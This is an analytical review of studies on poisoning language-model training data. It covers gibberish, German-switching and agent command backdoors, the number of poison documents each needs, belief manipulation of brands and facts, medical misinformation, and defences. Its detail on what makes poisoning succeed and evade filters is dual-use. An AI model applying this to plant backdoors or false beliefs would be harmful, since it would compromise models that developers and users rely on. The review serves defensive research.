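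However, the comparison across sizes varies both the model size and the amount of clean data. More clean data might weaken the backdoor, but a larger model also tends to learn more from each example, which might strengthen it, so the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and double the data are a cleaner test because they vary the dataset size but not the model size. In these runs, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poison documents regardless of dataset size. But the dataset sizes spanned only a fourfold range, and the researchers did not repeat the test with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

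Although attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, the safety margin may not be wide. In the runs with more documents, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 of them, while the 600-million-parameter model usually needed 150 or more. The minimum therefore seems to lie between 100 and 250 documents, perhaps closer to 100 for the larger models.

The two studies also roughly agree on how many poison tokens an attack needs. In Souly and colleagues' runs, gibberish backdoors failed with 168,000 tokens and worked with 420,000. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect with 1 million tokens but do not claim one with 100,000. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues used short chats as poison samples and measured the effect after post-training. Still, it shows that their rate of 0.001% and Souly and colleagues' later figure of 250 documents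 describe attacks of similar size.

Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers. It says that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any page into a training set, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer. The experiments did not test whether lengthening a single page works, because they used separate documents of similar length.

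### Switching from English to German

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German because, unlike a gibberish backdoor, it requires coherent text. They resumed training from released intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, instead of pretraining more models from scratch. Most runs started halfway through Pythia's original training and lasted 100 to 300 steps.

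In these experiments, each training step processed a batch of 1,024 examples and then updated the model's parameters. The researchers varied the share of poison samples in each poisoned batch and the number of clean batches between poisoned ones, which gave overall poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had trained on the same number of poison samples had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poisoning rates had trained on much more clean data.

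The attack took more poison samples in total when they made up half of each poisoned batch than when they made up a tenth. The researchers suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data. Each batch produces only one update, whether it contains 102 poison samples or 512. Poisoned text scattered across the web would rarely be this concentrated, so the effect should not hamper a realistic attack.

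In a further test, they took versions of Pythia from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison samples. They kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, the same for all three. The backdoor was strong after four poisoned batches in every case, so the extra clean data the later versions had seen did not protect them.

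Four batches contain 4,096 poison samples, far more than 250. Packing the samples together probably inflates this number, but the study does not establish how few scattered samples would plant the German backdoor. Even the lowest poisoning rate in the mixed-batch runs was about 600 times that of the 13-billion-parameter model with 250 documents. The Pythia experiments thus support the claim that the number of poison samples matters more than the poisoning rate, but they do not show that 250 are enough for another behaviour.

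### Decay under clean training

In the 72 models trained from scratch, poison documents appeared throughout training, so the final scores do not show whether a backdoor fades once the poison stops. Souly and colleagues tested this by continuing to train poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, and the speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data.

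The researchers compared three mixtures that had each produced success rates of nearly 100%. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so its early decline did not reliably indicate how long it would last. The researchers draw no general rule from three cases.

Clean training can also make a backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes also caused Pythia to switch to German. This happened less often as clean training continued, while the real trigger kept part of its effect. An attacker whose poison arrives early in training therefore risks a weaker backdoor, but one that testers are less likely to set off by accident.

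To imitate safety training, the researchers fine-tuned a poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. This reduced the attack success rate almost to zero, with or without general instruction training beforehand. The test favoured the defender because the examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about the German backdoor would have no reason to write them. Safety training contradicts harmful compliance in the same way, which may help explain why the harmful-compliance backdoor disappeared in Zhang and colleagues' models and the gibberish backdoor did not.

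*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which shares several authors with the two earlier studies, cites both as evidence that pretraining backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Some of Zhang and colleagues' attacks did, but Souly and colleagues do not claim this for theirs, and they write that they did not assess how likely backdoors are to survive realistic post-training.

### A backdoor in an agent

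That 2026 paper did test whether a backdoor survives post-training, and it used a more harmful behaviour. The models were agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and the backdoor made them run a command of the attacker's choice. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks correctly.

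They compared poison samples that imitated conversations, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, with samples that described the connection between trigger and command in prose. The prose worked much better. They also compared a rare trigger, which the attacker has to place in front of the agent, with an ordinary one that can occur naturally in a user's request. The table shows the results for the prose samples after all post-training, averaged over three runs.

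| Model | Rare trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Ordinary trigger, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 50.9% | 92.7% |

Clean models never produced the command, so even the small percentages result from the poison. But the percentages vary widely between runs. With the ordinary trigger and 32 attempts, they ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three 1.7-billion-parameter models.

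Supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, strengthened the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger and 32 attempts, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the increase to clean fine-tuning teaching the models the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, which allows the planted behaviour to appear. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

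The difference between the two triggers is harder to interpret because the researchers tested them on different requests. Requests with the ordinary trigger asked the agent to set something up, and a command like the planted one is a fairly natural response to such a request. Requests with the rare trigger concerned unrelated tasks. When the researchers ran the unrelated tasks without the trigger, the command almost never appeared, but they report no such check for the setup requests. Some of the 50.9% might therefore come from the type of request rather than the trigger, although poisoned models never produced the command after post-training on a separate set of ordinary tasks.

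Within each column of the table, success rises with model size. Every model trained on the same amount of data, so the poison count and poisoning rate were constant and cannot explain the increase. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trend for prompt leakage. If larger models do learn such associations more readily, that could offset the extra clean data they train on. Souly and colleagues' comparison across model sizes does not rule out this possibility.

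The 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents. In smaller tests, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that 250 documents had no effect in any of five runs after post-training. Each document was only about 200 tokens long, so the 250 contained an eighth as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250. But 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, did little better, with a best result of 1.4% on the 32-attempt count, or 0.07% for a single attempt. An amount of poison that reliably produces gibberish was therefore far from enough to plant this behaviour and have it survive post-training.

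These tests do not show whether the agent backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. Three models of different sizes each trained on 50,000 documents with the rare trigger, so the poisoning rate fell from about 0.07% for the smallest model to 0.01% for the largest. On the 32-attempt measure, the final success rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither the constant count nor the falling rate explains why the middle model had the highest success rate. The difference may be chance, since there was only one run at each size and runs in the main experiment varied widely.

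The prose samples would also be harder to filter out than imitation conversations, because they look like ordinary technical writing. Searching for the planted behaviour may not be enough either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught small models a secret response that appeared nowhere in the training data.

### How far the 250-document result extends

Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, two of the study's co-authors, write in an announcement on an Oxford research group's website that as few as 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". On its own, this sounds like a claim about any model. Anthropic more carefully limits the result to simple, low-stakes behaviours in the models tested, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

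The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Commercial developers train larger models, often on trillions of tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same 420,000 poison tokens would be 0.000004% of the data, about one-fortieth of the lowest rate in the study. Nothing in the results from 600 million to 13 billion parameters suggests that the backdoor would weaken at that scale, but none of these studies reached it. The 2026 agent experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters.

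Developers also often train a model on far more text than the Chinchilla-optimal amount, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. The study tested at most double that amount, and only on its two smaller models. If dilution matters at all, it should be easiest to see in a case like a 7-billion-parameter model trained on several trillion tokens, which would have a modest ability to learn from rare examples and a huge quantity of clean data.

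The planted behaviour limits poisoning at least as much as the size of the model does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of how several weaknesses in an agent might combine, accepts that the gibberish backdoor result makes poisoning more plausible, but notes that it does not prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. The failed 250-document runs with agents, published two months later, support that caution, although they used shorter documents and models much smaller than today's leading ones.

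The experiments also do not show that a planted backdoor is permanent. The German backdoor weakened under clean training and nearly vanished after targeted fine-tuning, while Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor and the agent backdoor both survived post-training at much higher poison counts. No one has yet shown the whole attack, from pretraining to a finished chatbot, at the scale of 250 documents. Souly and colleagues say they have not done so, because they do not show that any of their backdoors persists through realistic post-training.

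## Pretraining experiments that shift beliefs without a trigger

Belief manipulation works by repeating one claim in many forms. To make a model prefer the fictional Tarnwick kettle to a rival, Oskelby, an attacker would write many short texts comparing the two, each with a different reason to choose Tarnwick. Researchers who simulate this attack keep some comparisons out of the training data and later use them to test whether the model learned a general preference or only memorised sentences.

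The likelihood comparison can be written as a formula. For a question x, an answer y⁺ that favours Tarnwick and its mirror image y⁻, the test computes

Δ = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, token by token. If the model gives "Tarnwick kettles are quieter than Oskelby kettles" a probability of 3 in a billion and the reverse 2 in a billion, Δ is about 0.4. Any value above zero counts as a win for the attacker. A ratio of a thousand to one would also count as one win, so the score shows how often the preference points the attacker's way but not how strong it is.

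### Fifty products and fifty facts

Zhang and colleagues ran this attack alongside their three backdoors, on the same five model sizes and at the same poisoning rate of 0.1%. They chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, and randomly picked which product in each pair to favour. They also chose 50 factual comparisons and always favoured the false answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar.

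For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with one answer for each side. Forty went into the poison samples, which imitated chats, and ten were for testing. The poison totaled 100 million tokens. The paper's total of seven poisoning settings implies that one set of models trained on all 100 pairs. If so, each pair received about 1 million tokens, and its 40 short chats would have to repeat hundreds of times to reach that number.

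After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Model size did not clearly explain the differences. In one sample answer, the 7-billion-parameter model was asked whether Texas is larger than California. It replied that Texas is slightly smaller and invented an area for each state. This shows that the false belief can appear in a written answer, but the systematic results concern only likelihoods.

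### Lower rates and a range of model sizes

Zhang and colleagues did not test belief manipulation below 0.1%. Graf and colleagues did, in the last step of their study of web comments, at rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

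They took three brand pairs from the earlier study: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers that favour the first brand for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They used 40 in the poison samples and kept 20 for the test. They trained a separate model for each combination of brand pair, text format and poisoning rate, and the published scores are averages over the three pairs.

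Clean models chose the attacker's brand in 52% to 55% of comparisons, so the poisoning had almost no existing preference to overcome. Poisoning at a rate of 0.1% raised that share by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. At 0.001%, the increase was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest.

The format of the poison samples made little difference at this stage. Some samples labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", some used "Q" and "A", and some had no labels. At 0.1%, the 1.3-billion-parameter models moved by 19.0, 19.3 and 18.2 points respectively. An attacker therefore does not need the chat labels that would make such text easy to find.

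### The same results by poison count

Graf and colleagues report their results by poisoning rate. Because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, the same results can also be sorted by poison count:

poison tokens ≈ 40 × parameters × poisoning rate

The paper does not give these counts. The table applies the formula to the paper's results for the "User" and "Assistant" format. Shifts are in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size at the same stage.

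| Poison tokens | Model size | Poisoning rate | Shift after pretraining | Shift after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
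| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.0 million | 260 million | 0.01% | +15.1 | +2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 28.4 million | 709 million | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 |
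| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

After pretraining, the shift rises almost steadily with the poison count. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% trained on similar numbers of poison tokens and shifted by similar amounts, despite a tenfold difference in poisoning rate. At ten times those rates, the same two models also ended within a point of each other.

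The shift doesn't track the number of poison tokens perfectly. The 1.3-billion-parameter model with 520,000 poison tokens moved by 11.2 points, while the 150-million-parameter model with 600,000 moved by 16.0. That difference is larger than one would expect from the small gap in token counts, and its direction is consistent with the poisoning rate also mattering.

The table cannot separate the effect of count from that of model size. When two models have the same count, the larger one always has the lower rate, so faster learning in larger models could hide any dilution by the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues' comparison across model sizes has the same problem. Graf and colleagues did not vary the dataset size for a single model, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

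Above about 2.6 million poison tokens, adding more has little effect. A likely reason is repetition. The 40 poison samples, at roughly 50 tokens each, contain only about 2,000 tokens of distinct text, so at the largest count in the table the model saw each sample about 26,000 times. Once it has learned 40 answers, further copies may teach it little about the 20 test questions. More varied text might produce a larger shift, but the study does not test this.

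*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on documents asserting 40 false facts and found a similar levelling-off. The model's belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500.

### What remains after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on clean conversations and safety examples, which removed most of the shift. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, shifts of 11 to 19 points fell to between 2 and 3 points. Larger models generally lost more of the shift. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model, 28% and 25% in the next two, and 4% and 14% in the two largest.

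The number of poison tokens no longer predicts the size of the shift at this stage. The smallest model kept a 5.5-point shift from 260,000 poison tokens, twice the shift that the largest model kept from 52 million. A developer who fine-tunes a 1.3-billion-parameter model in this way would have much less reason to worry than the pretraining results suggest.

There are two reasons for caution about this. The final scores are imprecise, because three brand pairs with 20 test questions each make only 60 comparisons, and a shift of 2.6 points amounts to fewer than two of them changing. The researchers also tested each pretrained model in the format of its own poison samples but tested the fine-tuned models in a standard chat format, so some of the preference may have survived fine-tuning without carrying over to the new format.

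These results seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, whose belief attack persisted after supervised fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. However, Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable effect as persistence, and with ten test questions for each of 100 pairs they could detect a much smaller shift. Their poison samples were also more varied, with five chat formats and 4,000 different questions in all, which may have helped the preference carry over to a format absent from the poison. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

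### Claims that contradict what a model knows

A clean model had almost no preference between Citroen and Renault. Its answer about the capital of France should be harder to change, because its training data contained the correct answer many times. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested facts of this kind with continual pretraining, in which a developer resumes pretraining a finished model on new text.

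The researchers used four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and facts about 52 subjects, such as which animal runs fastest. All the new text was about these facts, in styles from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. The researchers varied how much of it was false, then looked at the models' written answers as well as the likelihoods.

| Share of the new text that was false | Answers that repeated the false claim |
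|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55% |

The paper's abstract reports the last result for shares of "50–100%", but the detailed results support it only for 90% and above. At most levels of poisoning, about 25–35% of answers matched neither the true nor the false version. Adding false text therefore mainly replaced correct answers with false ones rather than making the models vaguer.

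These percentages are shares of the text on one subject, so they should not be compared with a poisoning rate of 0.1% of a whole corpus. They suggest that a false claim competes with true statements about the same subject, which would make an obscure kettle brand an easier target than the capital of France. However, every run had the same length, so adding false statements also meant including fewer true ones, and the experiment cannot show whether the share or the number of false statements caused the change. The training text was also narrower than any developer would use to update a model.

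### Planted medical misinformation

Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University tested false medical claims in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they chose 20 topics in each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications) and searched for them in The Pile, a widely used public training corpus. About 4.5% of its documents mentioned at least one of the 60 topics.

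The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write false medical articles, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields with them, and trained models on the altered corpus. The models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics, and also more harmful content about medical subjects that the attack had not targeted.

They then reduced the poison to 0.001% of the training data, replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. This increased harmful content by 4.8%. Tangermann quotes this result, the study's best known, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*.

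This effect is modest, and the word "compromised" in Tangermann's headline overstates it. Carew, who summarised the study for clinicians, gives a p-value of 0.038, which means that if the poison had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 4% of the time. Carew also points out that the study used only one training dataset. TechSpot reports a different figure for the same poisoning rate, that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information, but this is hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for a clean model.

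The study's strength is how it measured harm. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that it used blinded clinical review, so reviewers judged passages the models had written without knowing which model wrote each one. Such passages are much closer to what a patient would read than a comparison of two likelihoods is. But *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, describes the prompts as adversarial, so the 4.8% may not apply to ordinary questions from patients.

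The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That figure applies the same poisoning rate to a dataset 20 times as large. If the number of poisoned articles matters more than their share of the data, as it did for Souly and colleagues' backdoors, far fewer might be enough. In these accounts, the estimate is the study's only link to Llama 2. NYU Langone, the researchers' medical centre, writes that they injected misinformation into popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2", but the experiments used altered copies of The Pile.

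### Why benchmarks missed the poison

The poisoned medical models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks tested. Each benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, so a model that has learned falsehoods about vaccines loses marks only if the questions cover those falsehoods. Even a model that picks the right option in an exam may write something harmful when a patient asks for advice.

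Tian and Rizoiu found that a general benchmark can reveal little about whether a model was trained on false statements. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities and tested it on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Its accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points, but accuracy fell almost as much in another copy trained on the same text with the correct capitals. The 0.3-point difference could easily be chance, so the extra training itself caused nearly all the loss.

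Alber and colleagues therefore proposed checking a medical model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and verified relationships between them. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks in the graph for the relationships the answer states between them. If an answer claims that a drug treats a disease and the graph contains no such relationship, the program flags the answer.

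In a simulation, the program caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its precision was 81.3%, according to the review article, so nearly one in five warnings was a false alarm. Harmful answers would probably be rarer in ordinary use than in the test, which would make a larger share of the warnings false. The program also depends on the graph being complete, because it cannot confirm a correct statement about a treatment too new to be in the graph.

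This method works without access to the training data or the model's parameters. But it needs a reliable reference, which exists for drug interactions and not for comparing two kettles. It also leaves the model unchanged. TechSpot reports that instruction tuning and prompt changes did not undo the poison's effects. In Graf and colleagues' larger models, however, fine-tuning removed most of the brand preferences. The two studies differ in their models, claims and measures, so they do not show that medical falsehoods are harder to remove than brand preferences.

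### From likelihoods to answers and decisions

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Graf and colleagues, the brand questions name both brands, whereas a real customer is more likely to just ask which kettle to buy. The tests also leave out everything else that affects a chatbot's reply, such as the operator's instructions, earlier messages and search results.

Tian and Rizoiu tested how far a planted belief spreads beyond the direct question. They continued training eight existing models (0.5 to 48 billion parameters) on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. For comparison, they trained matching models on the same text with the true capitals. In direct likelihood comparisons, the poisoned models chose the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

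The models then took part in a game in which a simple program had to find a country's capital among eight cities. The program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was one of four named cities, and picked the city that best fit the answers. The poisoned models led the program to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the clean models did.

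Part of this gap comes from the program, which can correct one wrong answer out of seven, but the gap was already present in the individual answers. When a question separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side in 42.4% of games, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. This is a clear effect, but far below the 100% the same model scored on direct questions.

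A likelihood test can also miss damage. With 500 false statements per capital, the smallest model still assigned a higher likelihood to the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which the program's choice changed from the true capital to the false one. The difference in likelihood had almost disappeared but had not reversed, so the test recorded no change. When the models wrote out their answers, some also named the false capital even though the true one had the higher likelihood.

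The poisoned models also made mistakes unrelated to the planted answer. One 9-billion-parameter model found the right capital in 61.7% of games, compared with 88.1% for its clean counterpart, but it chose the planted capital only about 10 points more often. The rest of the drop came from choosing cities unrelated to the attack. A test that counts only planted answers would miss these errors.

The game still uses likelihoods, because the researchers obtained each yes or no by comparing the probabilities of two fixed words. They also ran an experiment with open-ended answers, based on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for various fire offences and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

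The researchers trained copies of a model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on unrelated text, then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for unrelated text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so a search for the planted number would have missed more than half of the false answers. In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described "arrests for arson" produced the false story in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that described the charges correctly never produced it, whichever number they gave.

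These results show that planted text can affect ordinary written answers, but the conditions favoured the attack. The posts made up 1.76% of a short training run on an existing model, more than a thousand times the lowest rates in the pretraining experiments. The number of false answers varied between runs, from 2 to 8 out of 12. No experiment has yet measured how often a model poisoned in pretraining at 0.001% would produce a planted claim unprompted in conversation.

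## Theory: when the number of samples matters and when their share does

A simple calculation shows that whether the number of poison samples matters or their share of the training data does depends less on the trigger than on the amount of competing clean text. The common account of the pretraining experiments is still roughly right. It says that a backdoor needs a certain number of samples, while a distributional shift needs a certain share, because clean text competes with a claim about kettles, for example, but not with a trigger that it never contains.

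### A counting model

The model below is an illustration, and none of the studies tested it. Suppose that a corpus contains many discussions of whether Tarnwick or Oskelby makes the better kettle. In n_p poison samples the answer is Tarnwick, and in n_c clean samples it is Oskelby. Let p be the probability that the language model gives to Tarnwick. If training could choose p for this question alone, without affecting anything else, it would minimise

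loss = −n_p × log p − n_c × log(1 − p)

The minimum is at

p = n_p / (n_p + n_c)

so the language model gives the planted answer as often as it occurred in the training data.

The formula does not include the size of the corpus, which matters only because a larger corpus usually contains more clean text on the same question. If a fraction f of N clean documents addresses the question, then n_c = f × N. The table shows the probability of the planted answer with 250 poison samples. The largest corpus in the table is about the size of the Dolma 3 pool.

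| Clean documents on the same question | 10 million documents | 1 billion documents | 10 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (an unused trigger) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| 1 in a million | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.00025 |

For a topic that one document in a million covers, the smallest corpus contains 10 competing documents, and the planted answer has a probability of 250/260, or 0.96. A corpus of a billion documents contains 1,000 competing documents, and the probability falls to 250/1,250, or 0.2. The attacker needs as many poison samples as clean ones on the topic to reach even odds and nine times as many to reach 90%, so both numbers grow in proportion to the corpus.

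The second row looks almost the same as the first, even though it contains no trigger. Hardly anyone else has written about the subject, so the attacker needs a roughly fixed number of samples, just as with a trigger. This holds only while the data void lasts; if Tarnwick became a popular brand, thousands of independent reviews would compete with the attacker's pages in the next crawl. A trigger can lose its advantage in the same way if it is an ordinary phrase such as "James Bond", which appears in plenty of clean text.

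Only text that bears on the attacker's specific claim competes with it, not everything written on the topic. A page about descaling kettles adds little to n_c when the claim is that Tarnwick is better than Oskelby. An attacker who makes a very specific claim about a well-covered subject may therefore face almost no contrary text.

The continual-pretraining experiments by Churina and colleagues roughly test the formula. With 10% and 50% false text, it predicts that 10% and 50% of answers will repeat the false claim. The measured rates were lower, at 5–9% and 27–33%. This is expected because the models had already learned the true answers in their original pretraining, and those earlier documents also count toward n_c.

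### Why a handful of trigger samples is not enough

For an unused trigger, the formula gives a probability of 1 after a single poison sample, but in practice 100 samples failed to plant the gibberish backdoor at any model size.

The formula describes a learner that treats each context separately and trains until it fits the data perfectly. A language model instead uses the same parameters for every context and typically trains on each document only once or a few times. The poison has to overcome the model's strong tendency, learned from the rest of the corpus, to continue an unfamiliar phrase with coherent text.

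Adding a constant k to the denominator could represent this prior tendency, but with k = 150 the probability would rise too gradually to match the apparent threshold between 100 and 250 samples. It would be 0.40 after 100 samples, 0.63 after 250 and 0.77 after 500.

Souly and colleagues looked for a better curve by letting a program search through formulas built from basic operations such as powers and logarithms. They fitted these to their fine-tuning experiments, with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, switch to German, the search produced

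attack success rate = (2/N) ^ (0.9 ^ n_p)

where N is the number of training examples. With no poison samples, the rate is 2/N, which is close to zero. Each further sample makes the outer exponent a tenth smaller, so the rate stays low at first, climbs steeply and then levels off near 100%.

The curve also shows that the amount of clean data matters little. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poison samples needed for any given success rate by only about five, or by three or four under the corresponding formula for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, N. Under the counting model, poisoning a topic with competing text would take a hundred times as many samples for the same increase in dataset size.

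These formulas describe the shape of the results better than their exact values. The published constants for GPT-3.5 Turbo give an 80% success rate at 32 to 37 poison samples, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90, perhaps because the constants are heavily rounded. Souly and colleagues warn that a different range of data or different permitted operations could produce another equation. The near-independence from N is a fair summary of the range they tested, but the equation is not a good reason to expect the same at a billion times the size.

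### The gradient-step hypothesis

What sets the threshold may be the number of times training adjusts the model on poisoned data. For each batch of examples, the algorithm calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most increase the loss, and moves the parameters the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

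Souly and colleagues suggested that a backdoor needs a certain number of these steps in sequence because, in their Pythia runs, each poisoned sample had less effect when the poison was densely packed.

A plausible explanation is that the algorithm calculates the gradient of every sample in a batch at the same parameter values, so the gradients of 500 similar poison samples mostly point in the same direction. If the same samples are spread over several batches, each step starts from an updated model, and the new gradient can correct for what the model has not yet learned. Common optimisers also divide their steps by the recent size of the gradients, so five times as much poison in a batch does not necessarily move the parameters five times as far.

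This would explain why the required number of poisoned documents barely depends on the size of the corpus. When 250 documents are scattered among billions of tokens, nearly every one lands in a different batch. The model then takes about 250 training steps that include poison, whether the clean data contains 12 billion or 260 billion tokens.

Experiments with the learning rate support the idea that training steps matter. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with one example per batch, so each poison sample produced one step. At the highest learning rate tested, 20 poison samples were enough for a success rate above 80%. At one-sixteenth of that rate, the attack needed 90. If only the total distance the weights moved mattered, it would have needed about 320. The number of steps and the size of each one therefore both seem to matter.

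The timing of the poison matters for the same reason. When the researchers put all the poison samples at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack worked well with a constant learning rate, provided there were at least 100 samples. It worked poorly when the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, because the last steps were too small. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining too, so a poisoned document near the end may have less effect than the same one in the middle.

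However, backdoors cannot all need the same number of steps. The German backdoor took only four fully poisoned batches, whereas scattered gibberish documents seem to require 100 to 250 steps. The two experiments used different behaviours and models, but together they suggest that many weak steps can have the same effect as a few strong ones. The hypothesis is best understood as a claim that adding more poisoned samples to a batch has diminishing returns, and Souly and colleagues leave it for further investigation.

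It also doesn't explain why the clean batches between poisoned ones fail to undo the learning. In a larger corpus, the gaps between poisoned documents are longer, so the model has more time to forget. One result suggests that this may matter little because forgetting slows down. After Souly and colleagues stopped poisoning a late version of Pythia, the attack's success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, the rate falls no more between 100 and 1,000 clean steps than between 10 and 100. But they followed this decline for only about 1,000 steps, and the gaps in a trillion-token corpus could be much longer.

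### Damage to general quality

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything, because the poison and the clean text share the same parameters and learning one can interfere with learning the other. The counting model leaves out this interference. It predicts that a backdoor will not affect performance on ordinary text, because ordinary text does not contain the trigger and so has no poison samples competing with it.

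Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this interference. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens of web text. The poison samples were chats in which a trigger led to gibberish or to French. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one with the same design, number of tokens and training schedule. They then compared the two on clean text:

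Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05, or 5%. Writing ε for the poisoning rate, here the share of tokens, the researchers found that the results approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The constant C sets the size of the damage, and the exponent a determines how fast the damage shrinks as the poisoning rate ε falls. Suppose some amount of poison raises perplexity by 10%. The table shows how much of that increase remains after a tenfold cut in ε.

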